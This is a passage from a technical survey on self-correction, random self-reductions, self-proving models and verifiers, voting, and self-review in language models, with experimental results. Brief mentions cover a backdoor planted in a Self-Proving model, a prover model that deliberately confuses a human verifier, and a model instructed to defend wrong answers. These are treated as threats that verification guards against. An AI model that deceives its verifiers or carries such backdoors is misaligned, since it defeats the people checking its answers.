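| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The annotations are intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division with remainder. For 46 and 39, the remainders are 7, 4, 3 and 1, and an extended version of the algorithm also gives the coefficients −11 and 13. The model writes the divisor, then some of these steps, then the coefficients. A simple program removes the steps before the proof goes to the verifier.

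The annotated models did more than copy the arithmetic they had seen. A model that had learned only the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm could prove its answer only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within that many steps. At every annotation length tested, the models proved a larger share of answers than the share of such pairs.

Runs with annotations took about 75 minutes each on one graphics processor, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month.

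These models have no practical use, because Euclid's algorithm needs at most 20 divisions for numbers this small. The experiment shows that a network can learn to prove its answers, but that this is much harder than learning to give them.

### Repairing an answer or refusing it

The model trained only on answers is wrong 0.2% of the time, and its user can't tell when. With the annotated model, the user gets an answer that is certain to be right on 96% of inputs and a refusal on the other 4%. Most of the refused answers are right, since the model is wrong on only 1.4% of inputs. With the model trained on plain transcripts, the verifier rejects right answers on 38.5% of inputs to catch wrong ones on 1.2%.

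Self-correctors and verifiers also behave differently when the model is worse than expected:

| | Self-corrector | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Structure the function needs | Random self-reduction | Proof system with an efficient verifier |
| Assumption about the model | Error rate below a known limit | None |
| Result where the model is wrong | Right answer | Refusal |
| Result if the model is too inaccurate | Possibly wrong answers, without warning | More refusals |

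An attacker who plants a backdoor could therefore make a Self-Proving model useless on chosen inputs, but couldn't get the verifier to accept false answers there, except with probability s.

After a rejection, Amit and colleagues suggest running the model again or finding a better one. Another run can help only if the model's output is random, and each attempt adds another chance of accepting a wrong answer. If the soundness error is 1/3 and the model is always wrong on a given input, a user who keeps trying might accept a wrong answer after three attempts on average. The soundness error therefore has to be small compared with one divided by the number of attempts. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which tests language-model agents as provers, includes six families of tasks with soundness errors below 2⁻²³. At that level, the probability of accepting a wrong answer in 1,000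 attempts is at most 0.012%.

If the function also has a random self-reduction, self-correction can answer some of the inputs on which the model fails to prove its answer. Suppose a model proves 60% of its answers on uniformly random inputs to a linear function, but never proves its answer at x. The corrector can call the model on x + r and r, for a uniformly random r, and keep only the rounds in which the verifier accepts both answers. At least 20% of rounds pass, so the corrector needs at most five on average. Without a verifier, majority voting would need an accuracy above 75%. Freivalds' check can serve as the verifier for matrix multiplication, and a verifier could also pick the right candidate from a list decoder's output.

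### Which tasks have a verifier

All of this requires a formal definition of the right answer. Someone would first have to translate Bob's algebra question into formal terms, and the proof would cover only the translation. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL* trains models to write programs that pass a formal verifier, but it also audits each submitted program, and the audit's result overrides the verifier's.

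The definition can also cover tasks where an approximate answer is enough. If the task is to estimate how many primes lie below a given number, for example, the verifier must accept the exact count from an honest prover and reject any count that is off by more than a chosen margin. It may accept or reject inexact counts within that margin.

The verifier must also run much faster than the computation it checks, and the prover must be feasible to run. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in 2008 that both are possible for a large class of computations that run quickly on many parallel processors. For these, the verifier takes nearly linear time and the prover takes polynomial time. Many useful tasks fall outside this class or have no agreed formal definition. Each task also needs its own verifier and, with current training methods, its own model.

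One response is to train the verifier too, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) does. This weakens the guarantee, because the verifier is then usually accurate only on average. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies learned verifiers that accept no false reasoning on most problems drawn from a distribution, but on the remaining problems a false argument might pass every time.

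*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead keeps an algorithm as the verifier and extends the definition of the task to include computations that sometimes need a human judgment. It takes these judgments as correct by definition. The protocol is designed to let the verifier catch a false claim using only a few of them.

### When a person is the verifier

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the assumption that the verifier never makes mistakes. A person reviews a fixed claim by asking a language model for details and checking them. The analysis uses three numbers for each check:

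- q, an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes if the person makes no mistake
- c, a lower bound on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly
- a, a lower bound on the chance that an honest model supplies what the check needs.

Even if a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, it passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this bound. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or the limit on the number of checks is reached first.

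For a false claim, the expected score never rises, so by a version of Markov's inequality the score reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its replies. A true claim is accepted with probability at least the product of a × c over the checks needed, provided those checks fit within the limit. More checks therefore protect against false claims but give true ones more chances to fail.

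In one example, a person checks a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices modulo 101, with δ = 5%, so the score must reach 20. Each check is a version of Freivalds' method that catches a wrong product at least half the time. If the person is right about 99% of the time, each pass roughly doubles the score, which is 15.5 after four checks and 30.7 after five. After five checks, a false claim is accepted at most 3.3% of the time, and a true claim passes at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly gives a false-acceptance bound of 6.2%, which misses the 5% target. But the comparison depends on an assumed mental load for each method, and halving the load of direct multiplication lowers its bound to 3.4%.

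The method does much worse on a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If the schedule has a single conflict, a random check may catch it only 1% of the time, whereas a single wrong matrix entry changes the result for half of the random vectors. If the person carries out 90% of checks correctly, acceptance takes 332 passed checks, far more than the example's limit of 20, so it would be more sensible to check all 100 requirements once.

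The bounds on human reliability are also hard to establish, because they must hold for every possible conversation, including those in which the model deliberately presents accurate information in a confusing way. A success rate averaged over people and tasks isn't enough, for the same reason that a model's average accuracy isn't. Zhang and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

They report simulations in which a second language model acts as the verifier, mostly using data from *Trust but Verify* (2026). The verifier challenges the argument freely instead of running prescribed checks, so the theorems don't apply. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 15% of the wrong initial answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% of the right ones. When Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of runs, depending on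 the instructions.

On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the verifier accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. *Trust but Verify* attributes such failures to verifiers working at the limit of their knowledge, where they may miss flaws or reject sound arguments.

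## Experiments with self-reductions and trained networks

Correcting a model this way requires knowing a random self-reduction for its task. For about 40 years, experts derived these by hand. Erata and colleagues built Bitween, a program that searches for them automatically.

### How Bitween finds a formula

Bitween takes a program meant to compute some function, runs it at random but related points, such as x, r and x + r, and looks for an equation that connects the results. The points must be related because the equation doesn't hold between unrelated ones.

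One of its discoveries is for the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is common in neural networks.

1. Pick random pairs of x and r, and run the program at x, r, x + r and similar points. For the sigmoid, 15 pairs were enough.
2. Form all products of up to two or three of the results.
3. Use linear regression to express one of the results as a weighted sum of these products. Discard products with weights close to zero and fit again, until no more drop out.
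4. Round the remaining weights to simple fractions.
5. Use algebra software to check that the equation holds exactly.

For the sigmoid, the equation is equivalent to

σ(x + r) = σ(x)σ(r) + σ(x)σ(x + r) + σ(r)σ(x + r) − 2σ(x)σ(r)σ(x + r).

Solving this for σ(x) gives the self-reduction:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Erata and colleagues believe this self-reduction is the first one known for the sigmoid function σ. It works because the ratio σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, so dividing the ratio at x + r by the ratio at r gives the ratio at x. For example, if σ(r) = 3/4 and σ(x + r) = 6/7, the ratios are 3 and 6. The ratio at x is then 2, so σ(x) = 2/3.

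A self-reduction can be much easier to learn than the function itself. All parities satisfy f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), so we can write down their self-reduction without any data, but identifying a particular parity on n bits takes at least n labelled inputs. Erata and colleagues also prove that if there is enough data to learn a function, there is enough to find its self-reduction, although the search may take exponential time.

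### Results on 80 functions

The benchmark has 80 functions, including powers, logarithms, trigonometric functions, and the activation and loss functions used in machine learning. With a fixed set of queries (x + r, x − r, x × r, x and r), Bitween found at least one self-reduction for 43 of the functions (54%), in an average of five seconds per function on a laptop. Replacing linear regression with integer programming lowered the share to 51%, and two kinds of evolutionary search reached 38% and 32%.

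Many functions need queries outside the fixed set. For example, f(x) = e^(x²) satisfies f(x)f(r) = f(√(x² + r²)), which requires the query √(x² + r²). Erata and colleagues therefore let a language model propose queries and gave it Bitween's fitting and checking tools. With Claude Opus 4.1, this version found self-reductions for 64 of the 80 functions. They also ran each language model without these tools as a baseline.

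| Language model | Functions solved, without and with tools | Equations that failed the check, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62%, 59% | 112 of 472, 48 of 455 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60%, 66% | 153 of 574, 14 of 743 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64%, 80% | 172 of 711, 26 of 1,654 |

The tools' clearest benefit is fewer false positives. With them, the share of Claude Opus 4.1's proposed equations that failed the check fell from 24% to under 2%. The tools' effect on coverage is less consistent. GPT-OSS-120B, which used them least, solved slightly fewer functions when it had them.

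A true equation can fail the check. Claude Opus 4.1 with tools got no credit for the base-2 logarithm because all 11 of its equations failed, yet log₂(xy) = log₂ x + log₂ y is a textbook identity for positive numbers. The software may not have restricted the inputs to positive numbers.

The count of self-reductions, on the other hand, is probably too high. Erata and colleagues removed trivial equations by hand and warn that they may have missed some. Most of the 13 they count for 1/x² have forms like f(x + y) = 1/(x + y)², which just restates the function's definition.

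Even the best version found no self-reduction for 16 functions. These include most of the inverse trigonometric and inverse hyperbolic functions, as well as GELU and swish, two activation functions used in neural networks. The search covers only simple combinations of a few queries, so these failures don't rule out a self-reduction.

### From an identity to a corrector

Self-correction requires uniformly distributed queries as well as an equation that holds for all x and r. Bitween's benchmark functions take real numbers, which have no uniform distribution, so the experiments draw x and r from between −10 and 10. In the equation for e^(x²), the query √(x² + r²) is always at least as far from zero as x, so if a program were wrong on all large inputs, the corrector would fail for any large x.

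The sigmoid example has the same problem. Erata and colleagues' sample program computes e⁻ˣ from the first 30 terms of its power series and is accurate to within 0.3% between −10 and 10. To correct its answer at x = 9, we would call it at 9 + r, which can be as high as 19. About 35% of these queries are above 12, where the program's answers are useless. At 19, it returns almost 0 instead of almost 1.

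The formula can also magnify small errors. With x = 0 and r = 10, both σ(r) and σ(x + r) are about 0.99995. If the program's answer for σ(x + r) is too high by just 0.00001, the formula gives 0.56 for σ(x) instead of 0.5.

The program must also be nearly always right during Bitween's search. With 30 pairs and three calls per pair, a model with a 1% error rate would return at least one wrong value in about 60% of searches, if its errors are independent. Squared-error regression is sensitive to even one very wrong value.

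All 80 benchmark functions have known formulas, which the final check uses. Someone who has a function's formula seldom needs a trained model to compute the function. A task like translation has no formula to check against, and no known equation gives the translation of one sentence from the translations of random others. The experiments show that a computer can find self-reductions for functions that people can already write down, but Erata and colleagues don't report using any of these self-reductions to correct a trained network.

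### Scrambling a list of permutations

The task He and colleagues set for transformers, multiplying a list of permutations from the 60 in A₅, has an exact self-reduction. The task is an example of the word problem of a group, which is to compute the product of a list of the group's elements.

To scramble a list of two permutations, g₁ and g₂, we pick three random permutations h₀, h₁ and h₂ and compute

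s₁ = h₀⁻¹ g₁ h₁ and s₂ = h₁⁻¹ g₂ h₂,

where h⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes h. In the product s₁s₂, h₁ and h₁⁻¹ are next to each other and cancel, which leaves h₀⁻¹ g₁g₂ h₂. Multiplying by h₀ at the front and h₂⁻¹ at the end then gives g₁g₂. Longer lists work the same way.

As an example, take permutations of three objects, and let 312 stand for the one that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. Suppose the list is 213, 132, whose product is 312, and the random permutations are 321, 213 and 312. The scrambled list is then 321, 231. A model that multiplies it correctly returns 132. Since 231 undoes 312, the corrector computes 321 × 132 × 231, which is 312, the correct product.

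A random h₁ makes s₁ uniform for any h₀, and a random h₂ makes s₂ uniform for any s₁. The whole scrambled list is therefore uniformly random, and each round takes only one call. With scrambling, a model that is right on 90% of uniformly random lists is right with probability 90% on every list, and voting over several rounds raises this further.

This self-reduction is useless as a practical corrector, because scrambling a list of n permutations takes about 2n multiplications, while multiplying the list directly takes n − 1. But the scrambling steps don't depend on one another, so a circuit can do them all at once, whereas each step of direct multiplication depends on the previous result. He and colleagues use the self-reduction only in a proof about circuits and don't run it on their trained models.

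### From slightly better than guessing to exact

Voting can work here even if the model is right on fewer than half of the lists, because the random h₀ also scrambles the model's errors. If the model's answer differs from the right one by a permutation e, the corrected answer differs by h₀ e h₀⁻¹, which is equally likely to be any permutation of that form. In A₅, there are at least 12 such permutations for every e other than the identity. If a model is right on 10% of random lists, each wrong answer therefore gets at most 90%/12 = 7.5% of the votes, and the right answer wins. The same calculation works for any accuracy above 1/13, or about 7.7%.

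When accuracy is closer to the 1/60 that guessing achieves, the most common answer may be wrong, so the proof by He and colleagues uses the whole pattern of votes. The corrected answer differs from the true one by each of the 60 permutations with a frequency that is the same for every input list, so a circuit can store the 60 frequencies in a table. It then tries each of the 60 possible answers and picks the one for which the table best predicts the votes.

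Two answers could fit equally well only if some shift left the table almost unchanged. A₅ is a simple group, meaning it can't be broken down into smaller groups, and the proof uses this to show that every other shift would then do the same. All 60 frequencies would be nearly equal, and the model would be no better than guessing.

With enough rounds, the chance of failure on any one list falls below one in 60ⁿ. There are only 60ⁿ lists, so some fixed set of random choices works for all of them. Building these choices into the circuit gives a deterministic, fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size that multiplies every list exactly. A standard conjecture rules out such a circuit, which gives the theorem that one-pass transformers can't do noticeably better than guessing on long random lists.

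### Transformers with and without written steps

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers from scratch on uniformly random lists and tested them on 10,000 new ones. Some models learned to write down the running product after each element before answering. Others had to answer in a single pass, although their training included the correct running product at every position.

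The models that wrote out their steps got every tested list from A₅ right, up to length 128, the longest reported. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random symbols or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

That drop is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem, because it also occurred for groups whose products a single pass can compute, such as addition modulo 60. The drop shows that these models relied on their written steps, and the theorem is needed only to show that no other model could do without them.

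The single-pass models are a better test. Their accuracy on A₅ collapsed at length 16 with two layers and at length 64 with four, but with eight layers it was still 88.6% at length 64. He and colleagues also measured how far into a list each model could follow the running product:

| Layers | Elements followed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

For a given number of layers, this limit hardly changed as the lists grew. Writing down only some of the steps didn't help. Four-layer models did no better than guessing even when they recorded every second running product.

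These results agree with the theorem but can't confirm it. The theorem concerns lists that grow without limit, and it rests on an unproved conjecture. Training can also fail for other reasons. A fixed-depth circuit can multiply every list from A₄ × Z₅, one of the comparison groups, but the single-pass models were right only 25% of the time at length 128. They almost always narrowed the answer down to the correct set of four permutations, but chose among those four no better than chance.

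Self-correction would not have helped them. Scrambling spreads the wrong answers, which make up 75% of the total, evenly over the other three members of the set, so voting would end in a four-way tie. For A₅, self-correction would have worked whenever the model's accuracy was above the 7.7% threshold. With the eight-layer model at length 64, a majority vote over 25 scrambled copies would fail less than 0.1% of the time on any list.

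He and colleagues also gave the A₅ problem to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, describing the permutations as rotations of an object. With up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning, the model was right on 62% of lists of length 4, 29% at length 8 and 4% at length 16. Without reasoning, it was right at most 3% of the time. A few hundred scrambled copies of a list should be enough to correct its answers at length 8 but not at length 16.

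Nobody seems to have tried this, but the outcome is hardly in doubt because the queries have exactly the distribution on which He and colleagues measured the accuracy. An experiment would be more informative for a task where the query and test distributions might differ.

### Networks queried at related inputs

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that applies a self-corrector to a trained network and reports the error rate before and after correction. The correctors in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* protect hand-written cryptographic routines, not trained networks.

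The closest work comes from attacks on learning with errors. In that problem, s is a secret list of numbers, and each equation gives a list of coefficients a and the approximate value of the dot product a·s modulo q. *SALSA* (2022) trains a transformer to predict this value from a. Once more than 30% of the model's predictions are within a set distance of the right value, *SALSA* starts extracting the secret by changing one coefficient at a time and comparing the predictions.

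The extraction relies on linearity, as the corrector for linear functions does. If f(a) = a·s, then adding K to the i-th coefficient changes f by K × sᵢ. In the simplest case, each sᵢ is 0 or 1, so with q = 257 and K = 100, the output should stay the same when sᵢ is 0 and change by 100 when sᵢ is 1. *SALSA VERDE* (2023) makes this comparison on 128 coefficient lists for each sᵢ and adds up the differences.

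This can work even when the predictions are poor, because the two predictions only need to be consistent with each other. For example, if a model's answers were all too high by 50, the differences between them would still be right. *SALSA PICANTE* (2023) uses this to recover secrets early in training, while the model's accuracy is still low.

The choice of queries caused difficulties here too. *SALSA PICANTE* trains its model on preprocessed lists with non-uniform coefficients but queries it on uniformly random lists. *SALSA VERDE* draws its test lists from the training distribution, which it describes as much easier for the model. However, adding K to a coefficient can produce a list unlike any in training, so only the original lists are certain to follow that distribution.

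These attacks resemble the Goldreich–Levin algorithm more than a self-corrector, because they recover the hidden function and then no longer need the network. Papers on them report how many secrets were recovered, not how much more accurate the network's answers became. The attacks also work only for secrets with few non-zero entries. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) reports success with up to six non-zero entries out of 64, about double what earlier attacks of this kind could handle. However, its test leaves out the errors, and without them Gaussian elimination finds the secret directly.

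The discrete logarithm looks like an even better candidate for a direct test. Its self-reduction takes a single query. *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023) notes that a circuit that is right on a fraction p of all inputs can therefore be made right with probability at least p on every input. Each answer can be checked by computing the power, so p could be as low as 1%, in which case about 100 attempts would be enough on average.

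The difficulty is training a network to be right even 1% of the time when the modulus is large. *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (2023) argues that gradient-based training will most likely fail to learn even whether the logarithm is odd or even. Yet whether it is odd or even is easy to compute for a prime modulus p if the powers of the base include every non-zero number modulo p. Raising x to the power (p − 1)/2 gives 1 if the logarithm of x is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, 6³ = 216, which equals −1 modulo 7, and the logarithm of 6 to base 3 is 3, which is odd.

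## Voting and repeated sampling in language models

Many users of language models already run a model several times on one question, usually by repeating it, whereas a self-corrector asks different, random questions. The best-known method of repeated sampling is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes several separate chains of reasoning, and the user takes the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

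Wang and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than wrong ones do. This can be true of most questions but false for a particular one.

### When a vote helps

For a fixed question, let p be the probability that a sample gives the right answer and q the probability that it gives the most likely wrong one. As the number of independent samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. If p is larger than q, Chernoff's bound limits the chance that the wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one to

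(1 − (√p − √q)²)ᴺ.

If q is larger than p, the same expression bounds the chance that the right answer gets at least as many votes as the wrong one. Voting therefore corrects the output for an input only if the right answer is already the most common one for that input, though it doesn't have to be the majority. With p = 40% and q = 30%, that wrong answer has less than a 0.1% chance of winning a vote over 1,000 samples.

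Suppose each sample from a model has a 90% chance of being right on 80% of questions and a 30% chance on the other 20%, where all the wrong samples give the same answer. A single sample is right 78% of the time overall. With many votes, accuracy approaches 80%, because the model becomes almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second. With 101 votes, the chance of a right answer to a question in the second group falls from 30% to less than 1 in 6,000.

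In this example, accuracy rises from 82.1% with three votes to 82.6% with five, then falls towards 80% as more votes are added. A few votes are enough to settle the easy questions, and after that more votes only make right answers to the hard ones less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, by contrast, lists a steady rise in accuracy with the number of samples as a property of self-consistency.

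The outcome of a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers agree, not just on how often the model is right. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) considers a pool of 20 samples, eight of which are right. A vote among nine samples chosen at random from this pool is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong samples agree, and 97.8% if they all differ.

### Hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. Voting over 64 samples was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3%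 for Llama.

These counts include small losses. If a model answers a question correctly in 5% of its samples, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most five percentage points. The largest loss was 47 points, and a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. Llama's single-sample accuracy is also barely above the 25% that guessing achieves. The result provides little evidence about stronger models, but it shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on most questions.

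High agreement among samples did not make the vote reliable. Where at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on questions where fewer than half of its samples agreed. Bahuguna also tested a rule that stopped after eight samples if they mostly agreed and otherwise went on to 64. The rule saved samples but did not improve accuracy.

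Agreement among a model's samples is not always a more reliable sign of a correct answer in larger models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36% of those cases. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered that error rate to 28%. An exploratory check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence.

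### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

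Voting can't remove self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, because the samples don't disagree in a way that would reveal the mistake. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that measures how much the samples differ in meaning. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 50%. On Llama-3.1-8B's science answers, the detector scored 88% for inconsistent errors and 46% for self-consistent ones.

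Reasoning at length can make a model's errors less common but harder to outvote. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, leaving their weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. But the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence didn't reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

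A second model catches some repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Newer models may share more errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared test items, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models failed independently. Some overlap is unsurprising, since a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another, but it makes agreement between models weaker evidence that their answer is correct.

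### Asking a model to review its answer

Reviewing an answer has a cost that voting on a settled question doesn't, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two effects. Let A be the accuracy before the review, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and γ the share of right answers that it corrupts. Then

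change in accuracy = (1 − A)c − Aγ.

The review raises accuracy only if c, the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, is more than A/(1 − A) times γ, the fraction of right answers it corrupts, where A is the model's accuracy before review. That factor is 3 for a model that is 75% accurate and 19 for one that is 95% accurate. At 99.9% it is 999, so a review that corrupts more than about 0.1% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

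A more accurate model has fewer errors to correct, and those errors may be harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1% of theirs. At that rate, self-correction would lower the DeepSeek model's accuracy if it also changed more than about 1.1% of right answers to wrong ones.

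An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Reitich reanalyses, shows that self-review can lower a model's accuracy. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school mathematics problems before reviewing its answers and 183 afterwards. Since only 9 answers were wrong initially, it must have changed at least 8 and at most 17 right answers to wrong ones. When the experimenters used the known solutions to decide which answers to revise, the score rose to 195.

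Review works much better when the model can easily check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on reviewing their own solutions to satisfiability problems, where checking an assignment only requires substituting it into the formula. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75% of questions and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. Its accuracy only fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, even though it lost more than a third of the answers it initially had right.

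*The Calibration Floor* (2026) finds that for models with up to 12 billion parameters, most of the apparent gain from self-correction comes from the format of the answer. For example, a second pass may raise the score without correcting anything, by putting the same answer into a form that the grading program can read.

Models break fewer correct answers when they have outside evidence. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model reviewed speech transcripts that contained no errors. Working from the text alone, it altered between 12.8% and 31.9% of them, depending on the collection, and in one case changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it altered between 1.0% and 2.6%. Some of the changes affected only spelling, and some collections had few error-free transcripts, so the exact rates are uncertain. For code, tests can supply the evidence,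 but a model that revises without running them can break working programs. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them then failed. When the model also saw material from a second model, 100 failed.

A good balance of corrections and corruptions in review guarantees nothing about a particular question, because c and γ are averages over questions. A model may repeat the same wrong answer every time it checks.

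### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right every time across repeats and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Yet all five gave at least one right answer in every group, so they could solve each kind of task.

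Independent errors alone would produce much of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each of four tries, gets all four right only 88.5% of the time. A 3% error rate is therefore high for software that needs a long series of right answers, even though it is low for a single question.

Voting can remove only errors that vary across repeated runs. If a model fails on one variant every time, its answers to the other variants might help, provided all the variants have the same answer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

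Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general. Even a perfect score on these groups of questions would be no guarantee for the next one.

### Rephrasing the question

If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, an obvious remedy is to rephrase the question in several ways and vote over the answers. This resembles self-correction more than repeated sampling does, because it changes the input. Changing the input also exposes some agreement unrelated to the question's content. According to Althoubi, when Ding shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the model had partly been favouring certain positions.

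But models repeat many of their errors when a question is rephrased. Zhang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four finance datasets and changed them in ten ways, including rewording, translation and reordering the options. They made three variants for each kind of change and scored how well the answers agreed. Of the 2,014 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 60% had an agreement score of at least 0.8. When the change was rewording, 68.5% of the highly consistent errors were identical in every version.

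Answers with high agreement were still wrong less often than the others, 5.8% of the time compared with 33.7%, based on the counts that Zhang and colleagues give. This difference is very useful to someone who can send doubtful cases to a person. However, comparisons between models can show the opposite pattern. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) finds that models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to known mistakes, after accounting for their scores on medical benchmarks.

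A random self-reduction works because every query has the same distribution whatever the input is. Paraphrasing lacks this property. A paraphrase of a question about bond prices is still about bond prices, so a model that misunderstands the concept involved may be wrong on every paraphrase, however accurate it is on other questions.

Better paraphrases can't solve this, because a paraphrase must have the same answer as the original question. If paraphrases of x were uniform over all inputs, every input would have the same answer as x, and the function would be constant. Random self-reductions, such as the one for the discrete logarithm, avoid this by letting the answer change and then undoing the change. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody knows how to change the question into an unrelated one and then recover the original answer.

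Average accuracy therefore gives only a weak guarantee about voting over paraphrases. Suppose that a random paraphrase of a random test question follows the same distribution as the test questions, and that the model's error rate on them is ε. By Markov's inequality, the model is wrong on half or more of the paraphrases for at most a fraction 2ε of questions. Voting over many paraphrases is reliable on the rest. At ε = 5%, the vote can therefore fail on up to 10% of questions, twice the original error rate, if the errors are concentrated on those questions. With a random self-reduction, the model's error rate on the random queries is ε for every question, so the errors can't be concentrated in this way.

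The paraphrases may also be wrong, because a person or a model has to write them and a small change in wording can change the right answer.

Programs are easier to query at random, because their inputs usually have a known format. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to improve feedback on code that a language model writes. The model first writes several simple reference programs for the same task. The system runs these on about 1,000 random inputs, uses the pattern of agreement to estimate which one is most reliable, and tests the model's actual solution against it. With GPT-5.2 on 182 programming problems, correct code received misleading feedback in an average of 14.0 cases, compared with 113.2 under an existing method.

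This resembles the self-testing of programs for linear functions, but no theorem connects agreement with correctness. If most of the reference programs contain the same mistake, they may agree on the wrong output. Dong and colleagues also limit lists and similar inputs to 20 elements, so they miss errors that appear only on longer ones.

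## Whether the assumptions hold for general-purpose models

A self-corrector's guarantee depends on four conditions. The task must have one right answer for each input and a known random self-reduction, the model must be accurate on the corrector's queries, the corrector's own steps must be reliable, and the model's answer to each query must not depend on the other queries. All four can hold for multiplication modulo n. Open-ended questions usually don't meet the first condition, but the other three would still matter if someone found a self-reduction for a task that people give to language models.

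### One right answer and a known self-reduction

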